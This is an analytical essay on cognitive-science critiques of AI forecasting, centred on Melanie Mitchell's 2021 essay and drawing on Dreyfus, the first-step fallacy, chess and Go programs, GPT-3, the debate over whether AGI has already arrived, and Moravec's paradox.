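# Cognitive-science arguments that AI forecasters misjudge intelligence

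## The 2021 essay and the argument it makes

Researchers founded the field of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1950s and have been predicting ever since when a machine would match humans at every kind of thinking. Many of the predicted dates have passed without such a machine. Some cognitive scientists suspect that forecasters misjudge how far away it is because they misunderstand what intelligence is. Mitchell (2021) sets out this suspicion in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a short and much-disputed essay that traces overconfident predictions to four fallacies. Her forecasters include researchers, company heads, journalists and survey respondents. The word covers anyone who says when or whether AI will reach some ability.

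Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how people and machines form abstractions and draw analogies. She posted the essay as a preprint on 26 April 2021. *Mind Design III* (Haugeland, Craver and Klein, 2023), an MIT Press anthology of philosophy, psychology and AI, reprinted it in a part headed "What is Intelligence?", alongside Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". The idea came from a remark by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Fifty years after the 1956 workshop that launched the field, McCarthy said that "AI was harder than we thought." Mitchell told the podcast host Jim Rutt that the remark made her wonder why (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 036*, 2021).

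### Some terms

A narrow ability, such as a chess program's, is competence at one task or a small family of tasks. General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including new ones, though writers disagree about how many kinds and how high the standard should be. Mitchell told Rutt that "AI" in her title meant roughly what the field's founders had wanted, a machine that can do the things we take as marks of human intelligence, such as a robot housekeeper or an assistant that can answer any question.

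Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a program, loosely inspired by the brain, that passes numbers through layers of simulated neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are right. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Mitchell describes the basic procedure in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the connection strengths to make the actual next word more probable. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a good model gives "deserved" a much higher probability than "grapes". A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a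 scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

### Springs and winters

Mitchell starts with self-driving cars. Several carmakers had said they would bring them to market in 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. None of this had happened when she wrote. She then quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who warned in 1984 that funding for the whole field might collapse if autonomous vehicles "fail to roll".

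McDermott was describing a cycle. In an AI "spring", apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to promise more, and governments and companies fund them. In an AI "winter", progress stalls, and funding and jobs disappear. According to Mitchell, the field had gone through this cycle twice by 1990.

The first spring began in the late 1950s. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, declared that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (The 2021 essay gives this date, but Mitchell gives 1965 in The Yale Review.) Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.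 But in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a perceptron could compute, and in the early 1970s official reviews in Britain and the United States were bleak about the field's prospects. Both countries cut funding sharply.

Hopes rose again in the early 1980s with expert systems. To build one, engineers asked specialists in some domain how they made decisions and wrote the answers as rules. Japan and the United States launched large national programmes around the same time. The expert systems proved brittle, meaning that they failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Mitchell argues that the specialists relied on a great deal of everyday knowledge without realising it, so it never got into the rules. A second AI winter began at the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

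The current AI spring began around 2010, when data from the web and fast parallel chips made it practical to train neural networks with many layers, a method called deep learning. Forecasts of human-level AI then returned. Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 whose median answers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI at some point between 2040 and 2060. She also cites Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". Unlike Simon's and Minsky's dates, Legg's had not yet passed in 2021.

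When Mitchell posted the essay, the best-known AI system was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with about 175 billion adjustable connection strengths. It could continue a piece of text, often in prose that a person might have written. Other neural networks recognised speech and images, translated between languages, beat the world's best Go players and predicted how proteins fold. On several benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", the best systems had passed the measured human score. But Mitchell told Rutt that an ordinary conversation like theirs was still well beyond current AI, as was walking along a crowded pavement or making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public, came out nineteen months after the essay, and by 2026 Mitchell was writing that AI could converse on seemingly any topic.

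### Four fallacies, or five

In Mitchell's view, forecasters treat success at a narrow task as a step on a continuum toward general intelligence. They assume that the same tasks will be easy or hard for machines as for people. They describe programs and benchmarks in words for human abilities, such as "read", "learn" and "understand", and then start to take the words literally, a habit McDermott had named the wishful mnemonic. They also suppose that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer could have it without anything like a body.

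She did not insist on the word "fallacy". When Rutt objected that the wishful mnemonic is not really a fallacy, she agreed and called it a relative of one.

The number of fallacies also varied. Mitchell had presented the same material at a Santa Fe workshop in March 2021, and the workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), lists five fallacies from her talk. The fifth is the belief that one can characterise intelligence "purely", without regard to the limits, biases, strategies and goals of any particular kind of agent. According to the report, human learning relies on broad drives such as curiosity, specific tricks such as watching where other people look, and aims such as cooperation and imitation. These might be accidents of human design, or any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree, and Mitchell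 thought it hasty to assume they were accidents. In the essay she includes this point in the fallacy about the brain and the body. It would have been better to keep the two claims separate, because someone could hold that a mind needs no body and still doubt that it could do without drives or biases.

### The argument as premises

Mitchell never sets her argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction would be:

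1. Past forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic.
2. The optimism came, at least in part, from mistaken intuitions about intelligence.
3. Present forecasts rest on the same intuitions.
4. So present forecasts are probably too optimistic too.

This argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true, for instance if the technology has changed so much that bad intuitions no longer matter.

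Mitchell uses famous examples to argue that past forecasts predicted advances too early. The examples are striking, but she chose them because they failed, and she does not compare them with forecasts that came true or with predictions that AI would never do something it later did. A fuller count could confirm or weaken the pattern.

The argument depends most on the causal claim in step 2, which is also the hardest to establish. Mitchell shows that prominent forecasters held the intuitions she criticises. Her clearest example is Simon, who predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He also said that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, which dismisses the fast, unconscious work of perception. That view of cognition plausibly contributed to his forecast. But researchers have other reasons to promise early results, such as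 the need for funding, and people underestimate how long their projects will take even in fields unrelated to minds. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that the step-by-step fallacy resembles the planning fallacy, in that researchers expect progress to continue at its present rate when they should expect diminishing returns.

Misunderstanding intelligence doesn't by itself explain why people's mistakes about it should all be optimistic. Mitchell argues that we are "largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought processes", so we leave that complexity out when we estimate how hard a job is. This is a good explanation of why people underestimated how hard seeing and walking are. It gives less reason to expect the same bias about work that people do slowly and deliberately and can describe step by step.

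The evidence for step 3 is a set of recent quotations. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning, said that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Others called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell grants that AI researchers know these fallacies well but argues that they still commit them. The LessWrong reviewer disagreed about one of the fallacies, and thought machine-learning researchers had already learned that things easy for people can be hard for machines. Mitchell's quotations cannot settle this, because a few public remarks are little evidence of how several hundred survey respondents arrived at their dates.

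### What the conclusion could mean

Suppose the premises hold. It is still not obvious what they establish, and Mitchell's own wording slides between three different claims.

One claim is that human-level AI will arrive later than forecasters say. The title suggests this, and she told Rutt that she wanted to explain why people's timelines have always been so optimistic.

Another claim is that forecasters lack good reasons for their confidence, whatever the true date turns out to be. The essay supports this weaker claim much better. A forecaster who mistakes the name of a benchmark for the skill it is supposed to test has poor evidence, but we can't infer from that mistake how long the skill will take to build. The forecast could still be right, or even too pessimistic.

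The last complaint is that the target is ill-defined. In *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021), an interview with Jeremie Harris that came out a few weeks before the essay, Mitchell called "superintelligence" ill-defined. She also said that the term "general intelligence" needs fleshing out, though she disagreed with those who say there is no such thing. Millhouse and colleagues report her tentative view that intelligence involves an internal model of oneself and one's surroundings that can be run forward to make predictions, a close link to the ability to affect the world, and the ability to carry a lesson from one situation to a similar one. But this sketch gives no test for when a machine would qualify. Pressing this complaint also undercuts the claim that forecasters expect human-level AI too early, because nobody can judge that without saying what would count as human-level AI.

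Mitchell also treats optimism and overconfidence as the same thing. A forecast is optimistic if it puts a wanted event too early, and overconfident if it allows too little room for error. Simon's twenty-year forecast was both. The survey forecasts may be too early, but they are hardly overconfident. The median respondent gave even odds of the event happening by a date decades away, and Mitchell herself notes that the answers varied widely.

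### The missing numbers

In the essay, Mitchell gives no date of her own for human-level AI, no probability, and no result that would show her to be wrong. She told Rutt that she thinks intelligent machines are very possible. She also repeated someone else's estimate that general AI is a hundred Nobel prizes away, but said she did not know whether it was true.

Two days after the essay appeared, Eevee🔹 (2021) shared it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, in a post also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The same day, a commenter called lukeprog wished that "relative skeptics" such as Mitchell and the psychologist Gary Marcus would go beyond qualitative arguments, build models and publish quantified predictions, as several forecasters on the other side had done. lukeprog could not tell whether the two expected human-level AI sooner or later than those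 forecasters did. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, replied that Mitchell did speak of "century plus timelines here and there". In March 2023 he added a link to a tweet that he read as a vague retreat from those timelines.

I think the complaint is fair, or at least that the essay would be a better one with a number in it.

Mitchell does not indicate in the essay how far she disagreed with the survey respondents of 2016 and 2018. Expecting human-level AI in 2070 would have been a modest disagreement, while expecting it in 2200 would have meant rejecting their view altogether.

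Mitchell has some reason to give no forecast of her own. If nobody understands intelligence well enough to forecast it, hers would be as unfounded as the ones she criticises. But that ignorance spreads the odds over early dates as well as late ones. When Rutt suggested that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, she answered that we don't know how long the long run is. If so, a forecaster who is sure that human-level AI will arrive within ten years is overconfident, and so is one who is sure it will take longer, and the argument no longer shows that forecasters are too optimistic.

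Mitchell also did not name evidence that would change her mind. Harris asked whether she would reconsider the need for a social upbringing if an AI system could predict what a typical person would do, and she said she did not know. Her firmest commitment in that interview was a bet that no system could reach human-level intelligence without something like growing up in the human social and cultural world. The essay does plainly state some things machines could not do in 2021, such as play charades. Later systems can be checked against those statements, though Mitchell offered them as descriptions of machines at the time, not as forecasts.

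## Whether progress on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, commentators hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM later called Watson, a program that answered quiz questions, "a first step into cognitive systems". Mitchell cites such remarks as examples of her first fallacy, the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She argues that people who see a machine do something amazing often assume the whole field is that much further along. Critics call this assumption the first-step fallacy and have objected to it for nearly as long as the field has existed.

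### From machine translation to the monkey in the tree

The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University who studied machine translation. By 1954 engineers had a mechanical dictionary, which split a text into words or groups of words and replaced each with its counterpart in another language. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's account of what happened next. Researchers solved a great many problems in the first year and came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed". For example, a word often has several possible translations, and nobody knew how to make a program pick the right one from the context. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, Bar-Hillel (1959) had already called fully automatic, high-quality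 translation an unreasonable aim.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose paper grew out of a talk at the RAND Corporation, found the same pattern in other parts of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. At the time, chess programs had at best beaten a beginner on a reduced board and played two "passable amateur games" on a full one. Simon and two colleagues then wrote their own program and, based on it, announced that only "moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from the problem-solving they had predicted. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

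A geometry program proved an elementary theorem about isosceles triangles. A leading researcher praised it for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof was already known around 300 AD.

Two other researchers had defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Mitchell's version, which has a monkey instead of a man, comes from a 2012 paper in which Dreyfus credits the line to his brother Stuart, an engineer. Dreyfus describes the fallacy there as the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress".

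### What "on a continuum" can mean

The joke works because the monkey really is a little closer to the moon. To find the monkey's mistake, we have to separate three things people mean when they say that narrow and general intelligence are on a continuum.

People who count progress on narrow tasks as progress toward general intelligence may mean that narrow and general intelligence sit on the same scale of ability. A chess program can do one thing, a person can do many thousands, and a system could fall anywhere in between. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a LessWrong post, puts rough numbers on such a scale. If full general intelligence is 100 percent, the reviewer guesses that chess is 0.001 percent and GPT-3 is 1 percent, but admits that these numbers come from a dumb heuristic. The heights of treetops and the moon can also be measured on one scale, yet climbing taller trees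 is not a way to reach the moon, so even accurate numbers would not show that progress on narrow tasks leads to general intelligence.

A stronger claim is that the method behind a narrow success would produce general intelligence if engineers gave it more data, faster chips or more hours of work. The equivalent claim would be false of climbing trees to reach the moon, because a taller tree gets the climber only a little closer and trees grow only so tall.

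The remaining claim is that success on a narrow task is evidence that general intelligence will come sooner than we thought. This can be true even when the method doesn't extend beyond that task. The success may attract money and talent to the field, or show that a supposed obstacle never existed.

Mitchell's argument is about forecasts, so she only needs to reject the claim that progress on narrow tasks is evidence of progress toward general intelligence. She can accept that chess programs and people are on a common scale. Her best reason for rejecting the claim about evidence is that the methods used for narrow tasks don't extend to general intelligence, so most of the dispute is about whether they do.

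A narrow success can still be some evidence of progress toward general AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of general AI within thirty years at 20 percent, and then a program becomes chess champion. If this was 90 percent likely with general AI coming within thirty years and 80 percent likely without it, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, raises the forecast from 20 percent to 22. Had the victory been only 30 percent likely in the second case, the forecast would rise to 43 percent. The strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the success would have been if general intelligence were still a long way off. Forecasters commit the first-step fallacy when they ignore this and treat every success as strong evidence.

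### Why Dreyfus expected progress to stop

Dreyfus saw that a record of disappointments would not prove his case. Diminishing returns, he wrote, might mean that the field was on a continuum where each gain is harder to make than the last, as when an object approaches the speed of light. They might also mean that it faced a discontinuity, like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. Progress slows in both cases, so we can't tell from the slowdown alone which one applies.

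Dreyfus returned to the point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, where the philosopher Bernard Williams had reviewed his book. Williams agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence, but Dreyfus thought he had missed the main argument. One critic of AI, who wanted to end all British funding for it, had argued only that present hopes were unjustified because past hopes had failed. Dreyfus objected that this critic had no answer to someone who said that better programs were about to arrive. Dreyfus claimed to have done more by explaining why the failures came exactly where they did. Mitchell's argument is open to the same objection wherever it relies on the record of failed predictions.

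Dreyfus's explanation is easiest to follow in chess. The programs of the time "counted out", working through possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on. If every position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 810,000 sequences. Human players consider fewer than a hundred positions. Dreyfus examined a transcript of a player thinking aloud, who begins by noticing that an enemy rook is undefended. The player does not seem to have checked the pieces one by one. Something about the whole board drew his attention to the rook, and he started to count out moves only after that. Dreyfus called this "zeroing in". He argued that no program did anything like it and that nobody knew how to write one that would. A program could therefore do well on games simple enough for counting out, but would stall on the rest.

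Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that failing to imagine an algorithm is no reason to think none exists. This is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility but a weaker one to the claim about forecasts, because a forecaster who has no idea how a program will do something has little basis for predicting that it will do it within ten years.

### Chess

Deep Blue won at chess by searching through possible moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out." Its special-purpose chips examined around 200 million positions a second, and its programmers supplied much of its chess knowledge. Dreyfus was therefore wrong to think that strong play requires seeing the board as humans do. Simon was also wrong, because he expected a computer to become champion thirty years earlier than one did.

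Deep Blue's success at chess was hardly progress toward general intelligence. The program could not play draughts or read a newspaper. A forecaster in 1997 who understood how it worked had no reason to expect that searching more positions per second would lead to a program that could do these things.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the moon project was well under way while a machine that could read ordinary books and journals seemed to be receding over the horizon. Computers have since made progress on this and the other tasks on his list. They now read print, recognise objects in photographs and translate between hundreds of languages. Almost all of this progress came from deep learning rather than from improving the programs that Dreyfus criticised. He had written that significant advances in the hard areas would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain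 as the only existing prototype. Neural networks fit that description only in part, because they run on ordinary digital computers.

Dreyfus was right that the early methods would not extend, but that didn't mean the tasks themselves were impossible, or even very far off. Any forecast based on the limits of today's methods has this weakness, because it leaves out methods that researchers haven't found yet.

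### Go and other games

The LessWrong reviewer's first objection to Mitchell is that methods developed for one task often work on others. The reviewer writes that after programs had mastered chess, researchers could "easily" apply the techniques to other problems that involve searching a tree of possibilities. The reviewer compares chess to an NP-complete problem, for which a fast method would also give a fast method for a whole class of problems. According to the reviewer, reusing methods this way is how DeepMind got from AlphaGo to MuZero so quickly.

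The comparison makes Deep Blue look more impressive than it was. AlphaGo did not beat a top Go professional until 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory. A Go position allows far more moves than a chess position, and nobody could write good rules for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo needed neural networks, which Deep Blue lacked, to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and it searched only the lines of play that looked worthwhile. This is fairly close to a mechanical version of zeroing in.

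The steps after AlphaGo support the reviewer much better, because the designers made the method more general at each step, in only a few years. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successors learned from self-play alone, and one of them mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. MuZero then learned all three without being given the rules to use in its search, and it learned dozens of Atari video games by the same procedure.

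But MuZero was trained from scratch on each game, so a copy trained on Go had learned nothing about chess. The method was general over a class of problems, but each trained system was still narrow. The class was also limited, since these games all have a clear score and let a program practise millions of times without risk. Charades, which Mitchell mentions as a game beyond the AI of 2021, has neither feature. The sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero therefore shows that a method can extend a long way from one narrow success, but not that it extends to every task.

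The reviewer accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, and that people tend to see an advance as less narrow than it is.

### GPT-3

Of Mitchell's examples, GPT-3 has held up the worst. Its developers trained it only to predict text but found that it could pick up other tasks from a few examples. A user could type three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would often supply the French. The same network could answer trivia questions or do simple sums without any change to the strengths of its connections, whereas MuZero's designers had to retrain it for each game.

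This makes it hard to say whether GPT-3 was narrow. It had one training task, but the text it had to predict contained arguments, recipes, code and chess commentary, and predicting all of it well takes many skills. The reviewer was right to object when Mitchell put GPT-3 in the same list as Deep Blue.

The reviewer also claims that a later version, trained on enough of the reviewer's own writing, would be indistinguishable from the real person. This assumes the point in dispute. Enough text might produce that result, but nobody has written enough to find out, and a method that works with unlimited data may be useless with the data that exist.

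The later development of language models is better evidence than the thought experiment. Developers made the models much larger, trained them on more text and added stages of training in following instructions and solving problems. The resulting systems can hold a conversation on almost any subject. Even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who deny that general intelligence has arrived, accept that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics. Those who called GPT-3 a step toward something more general got a good deal right. The added stages of training complicate the case, since prediction alone did not produce these systems. But GPT-3 and its successors have far more of their method in common than Deep Blue and MuZero do.

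In the 2021 essay, Mitchell follows Dreyfus in naming common sense as the "unexpected obstacle" on the supposed continuum from narrow to general intelligence. This claim is about one particular ability and needs separate evidence.

### Whether abilities rise together

If intelligence were one quantity, progress on a narrow task might indicate progress on all other tasks. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they can summarize much of this pattern with a single number per person, called the general factor.

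Suppose we give four tests to many language models and find that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relation.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
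| History | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

We now look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from one model to the next. Every pair of tests has the same correlation, so the best weights are equal. Each row of the table adds up to 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.1, which is the first eigenvalue and measures how much of the variance the weighted sum accounts for. Each test contributes 1 unit of variance, so the total is 4 and the weighted sum accounts for 3.1/4, or 77.5 percent. The other three eigenvalues are 0.3 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and no weighted sum would account for more than 25 percent.

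(This calculation is a principal component analysis. A factor analysis first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, and in this example it would give the general factor 70 percent.)

A figure of 77.5 percent does not by itself show that the models have more or less of one underlying thing, because four unconnected abilities could produce the same table. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.84 with the amount of computing used in training, and the tests share nothing else. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7. If we compared only models trained with the same amount of computing, the correlation would disappear. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages because older children tend to have bigger feet and know more words.

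Shared training data could have a similar effect. Language models learn from much the same web text, and a developer who improves the data often adds mathematics, code and practice questions at once. Many models are also adapted copies of a few others, so a table of hundreds of models may contain far fewer independent cases. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resemble them. Scores on several tests will then rise together because developers have trained for all of them.

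These explanations count against the idea of a single underlying ability, but they weaken the forecaster's case less. If more computing and more data raise scores on reading, arithmetic, coding and history together, then one method is improving many abilities, whether or not a single general intelligence underlies them. That is close to what the forecaster wanted to show. Scores that rise only because developers trained on the tests would not support that case.

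A general factor also doesn't cover abilities that the tests leave out. Four written tests don't show whether a system could tidy a kitchen, or learn a new job over several months and remember it. A high average can hide large gaps too. A system that scores 60 on each of ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 on six and 0 on four. The second system would be better at many single tasks but useless for a job that needed all ten abilities. Whether we call it more, less or equally general depends on what we want to use the word for.

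### Has general intelligence already arrived?

The question of what counts as general intelligence became a public dispute in 2026, when Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Under their definition, which appears in Salvaggio's critical essay *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), a general intelligence needs enough breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They use clear cases to decide how much is enough. We call people generally intelligent even though no person is perfect or excels at everything, and Chen and colleagues hold machines to the same standard. A calculator or a chess program lacks the breadth to meet it, but they think current language models do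 meet it.

In a reply in *Nature* and a longer version posted separately, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that success on a fixed set of tests was never enough. They cite a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues for the same standard, which requires robustness, dependable performance beyond selected benchmarks and resistance to systematic failure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems fall short on all three.

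They also appeal to a formal definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. In this definition, an agent's intelligence is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is how well the agent does in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. This definition rewards breadth, but it puts every agent, from a thermostat upward, on one continuous scale with no threshold at which general intelligence begins. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can therefore use it to show that breadth matters, but not that language models have too little of it.

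Their evidence about actual systems is mixed. They are right that people can fool themselves with tests. Long before the systems now in dispute, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. It relied on conversational tricks and gullible judges. They also cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately after researchers removed key information from the input, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. That is a failure of flexibility, and Chen and colleagues would need to explain why it doesn't matter.

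The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but this is itself a forecast, and it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They also cite analyses from 2023 in which the best systems could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. Developers had replaced those systems several times by 2026.

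Quattrociocchi and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they hadn't seen before, yet nobody thinks pigeons reason as we do. In a more recent study, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

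This last finding is useful, but it doesn't quite support the objection. Answering confidently where a careful person would hold back is a difference in behaviour, which a better test would detect and a developer could try to correct. The hidden processes matter for forecasting only if they eventually lead to different behaviour.

Salvaggio objects that testing language models on their text is circular. Engineers build the models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so passing a test for that resemblance proves little. Salvaggio thinks we should say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. He makes an exception for computer code, because code either runs or doesn't. The exception should also cover mathematical proofs and chess moves, which can be checked without asking whether their author was thinking. Forecasters can therefore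 assess many of the abilities they care about without deciding whether a model thinks.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as general intelligence, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, compares two questions from one survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the report, people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions even when they agree on the definition.

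### The view that there is no such thing

A more radical position is that nobody will build a general intelligence, because even humans don't have one. Goldfeder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and their co-authors defend it in a paper described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised, and that it feels general to us only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best human chess player in the world, but he is good only in comparison with other people, since computers play far better.

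They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single algorithm can be the best on all possible problems. For example, suppose we see two binary digits and have to guess a third. If we count every possible sequence equally, 0 comes next in half the cases and 1 in the other half, whatever the first two digits were, so any rule for guessing will be right exactly half the time. A rule that does well on sequences with a pattern must do correspondingly badly on the rest.

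Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already answered a similar argument. He said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". LeCun and his co-authors reply that even under ideal conditions a human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

Hassabis has the stronger argument in this exchange. The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all of those problems are patternless noise that no person or machine will ever need to solve. An intelligence could fail at all of these and still handle physics, cooking and office politics, which is as much generality as anyone working on AI has wanted. The example of Carlsen shows that human chess is far from the best possible chess, but this limit on the depth of human ability doesn't bear on its breadth.

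The paper is more useful when LeCun and his co-authors suggest judging systems by how quickly and reliably they learn new tasks, instead of by a checklist of tasks they can already do. By this measure, MuZero's ability to learn dozens of games counts for more than Deep Blue's mastery of one, though MuZero needed an enormous amount of practice on each. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from three examples counts for more still, at least when the task resembled something in its training data.

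Mitchell believes that general intelligence exists, so she can't deny it to support her claim that the first fallacy is a mistake. Denying it wouldn't help her much anyway, because a forecaster who gave up the term could still predict when machines will learn to do each of the important things that people do. Every narrow success would then be progress, because it would remove an item from a list of those things.

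## Moravec's paradox and what it claims

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is to estimate how long machines will take to master a task by how hard it is for people. Small children can tell a cat from a dog and few adults can do calculus, so a forecaster who reasons this way might expect computers to recognise pets long before they solve integrals. Mitchell answers with Marvin Minsky's phrase "easy things are hard".

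Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

### Five hours to cross a room

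Moravec had met the problem in his own laboratory. His *Robots That Rove* (1984) describes the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera. The computer that steered it processed the camera's pictures for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move, so crossing a large room took about five hours. Yet computers of the time did arithmetic millions of times faster than people, and expert systems reasoned about narrow problems at roughly human speed.

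Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been developing senses and muscle control for a billion years, and common sense for perhaps a million. In this early version of the argument, high-level thinking is a few thousand years old and "little more than a parlor trick", though in 1988 he put the age of abstract thought at up to 100,000 years. Natural selection has therefore had time to organise large parts of the brain very efficiently for seeing and moving, but hardly any time to do so for arithmetic.

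People are slow at arithmetic because the brain is badly arranged for it, and Moravec illustrated the wasted capacity with a calculation. An adding machine made by rewiring one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons would add a thousand numbers a second. The whole brain, rewired in the same way, would add 100,000 times faster than a typical computer of 1984.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The longer natural selection has worked on a valuable skill, the more efficiently the brain performs it.
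2. Perception and movement are very old, and deliberate reasoning is recent.
3. So a computer needs much more power to match people at perception and movement than at reasoning.
4. The old skills run without conscious effort, so people think they are simple and underestimate what a machine would need.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave rough numbers for the third step. He estimated that matching the human retina would take a billion calculations a second, and matching the whole brain ten trillion. By his reckoning, an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception, movement and the common sense that goes with them.

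All these figures compare machines with people, so part of the paradox comes from the measurement itself. A task counts as hard for a machine if the machine can't do it as well as we can, and that standard is highest where we are best. Moravec later drew a picture of this, which *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces. In it, computers' potential extends evenly over all tasks, while human ability forms a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. If machine ability were that even, machines would compare worst with us wherever we are strongest, whether or not evolution had made us strong there.

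### Simon, Ng and the game of Go

Mitchell uses the paradox against three remarks by AI researchers. Her case is clearest against Herbert Simon, who dismissed whatever the mind does in under 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. Most early AI programs followed this view in practice, reasoning about scenes that a programmer had already described in symbols. If Moravec is right, the programmer had done the larger part of the work, and researchers who didn't count that part would naturally think they were close to finishing.

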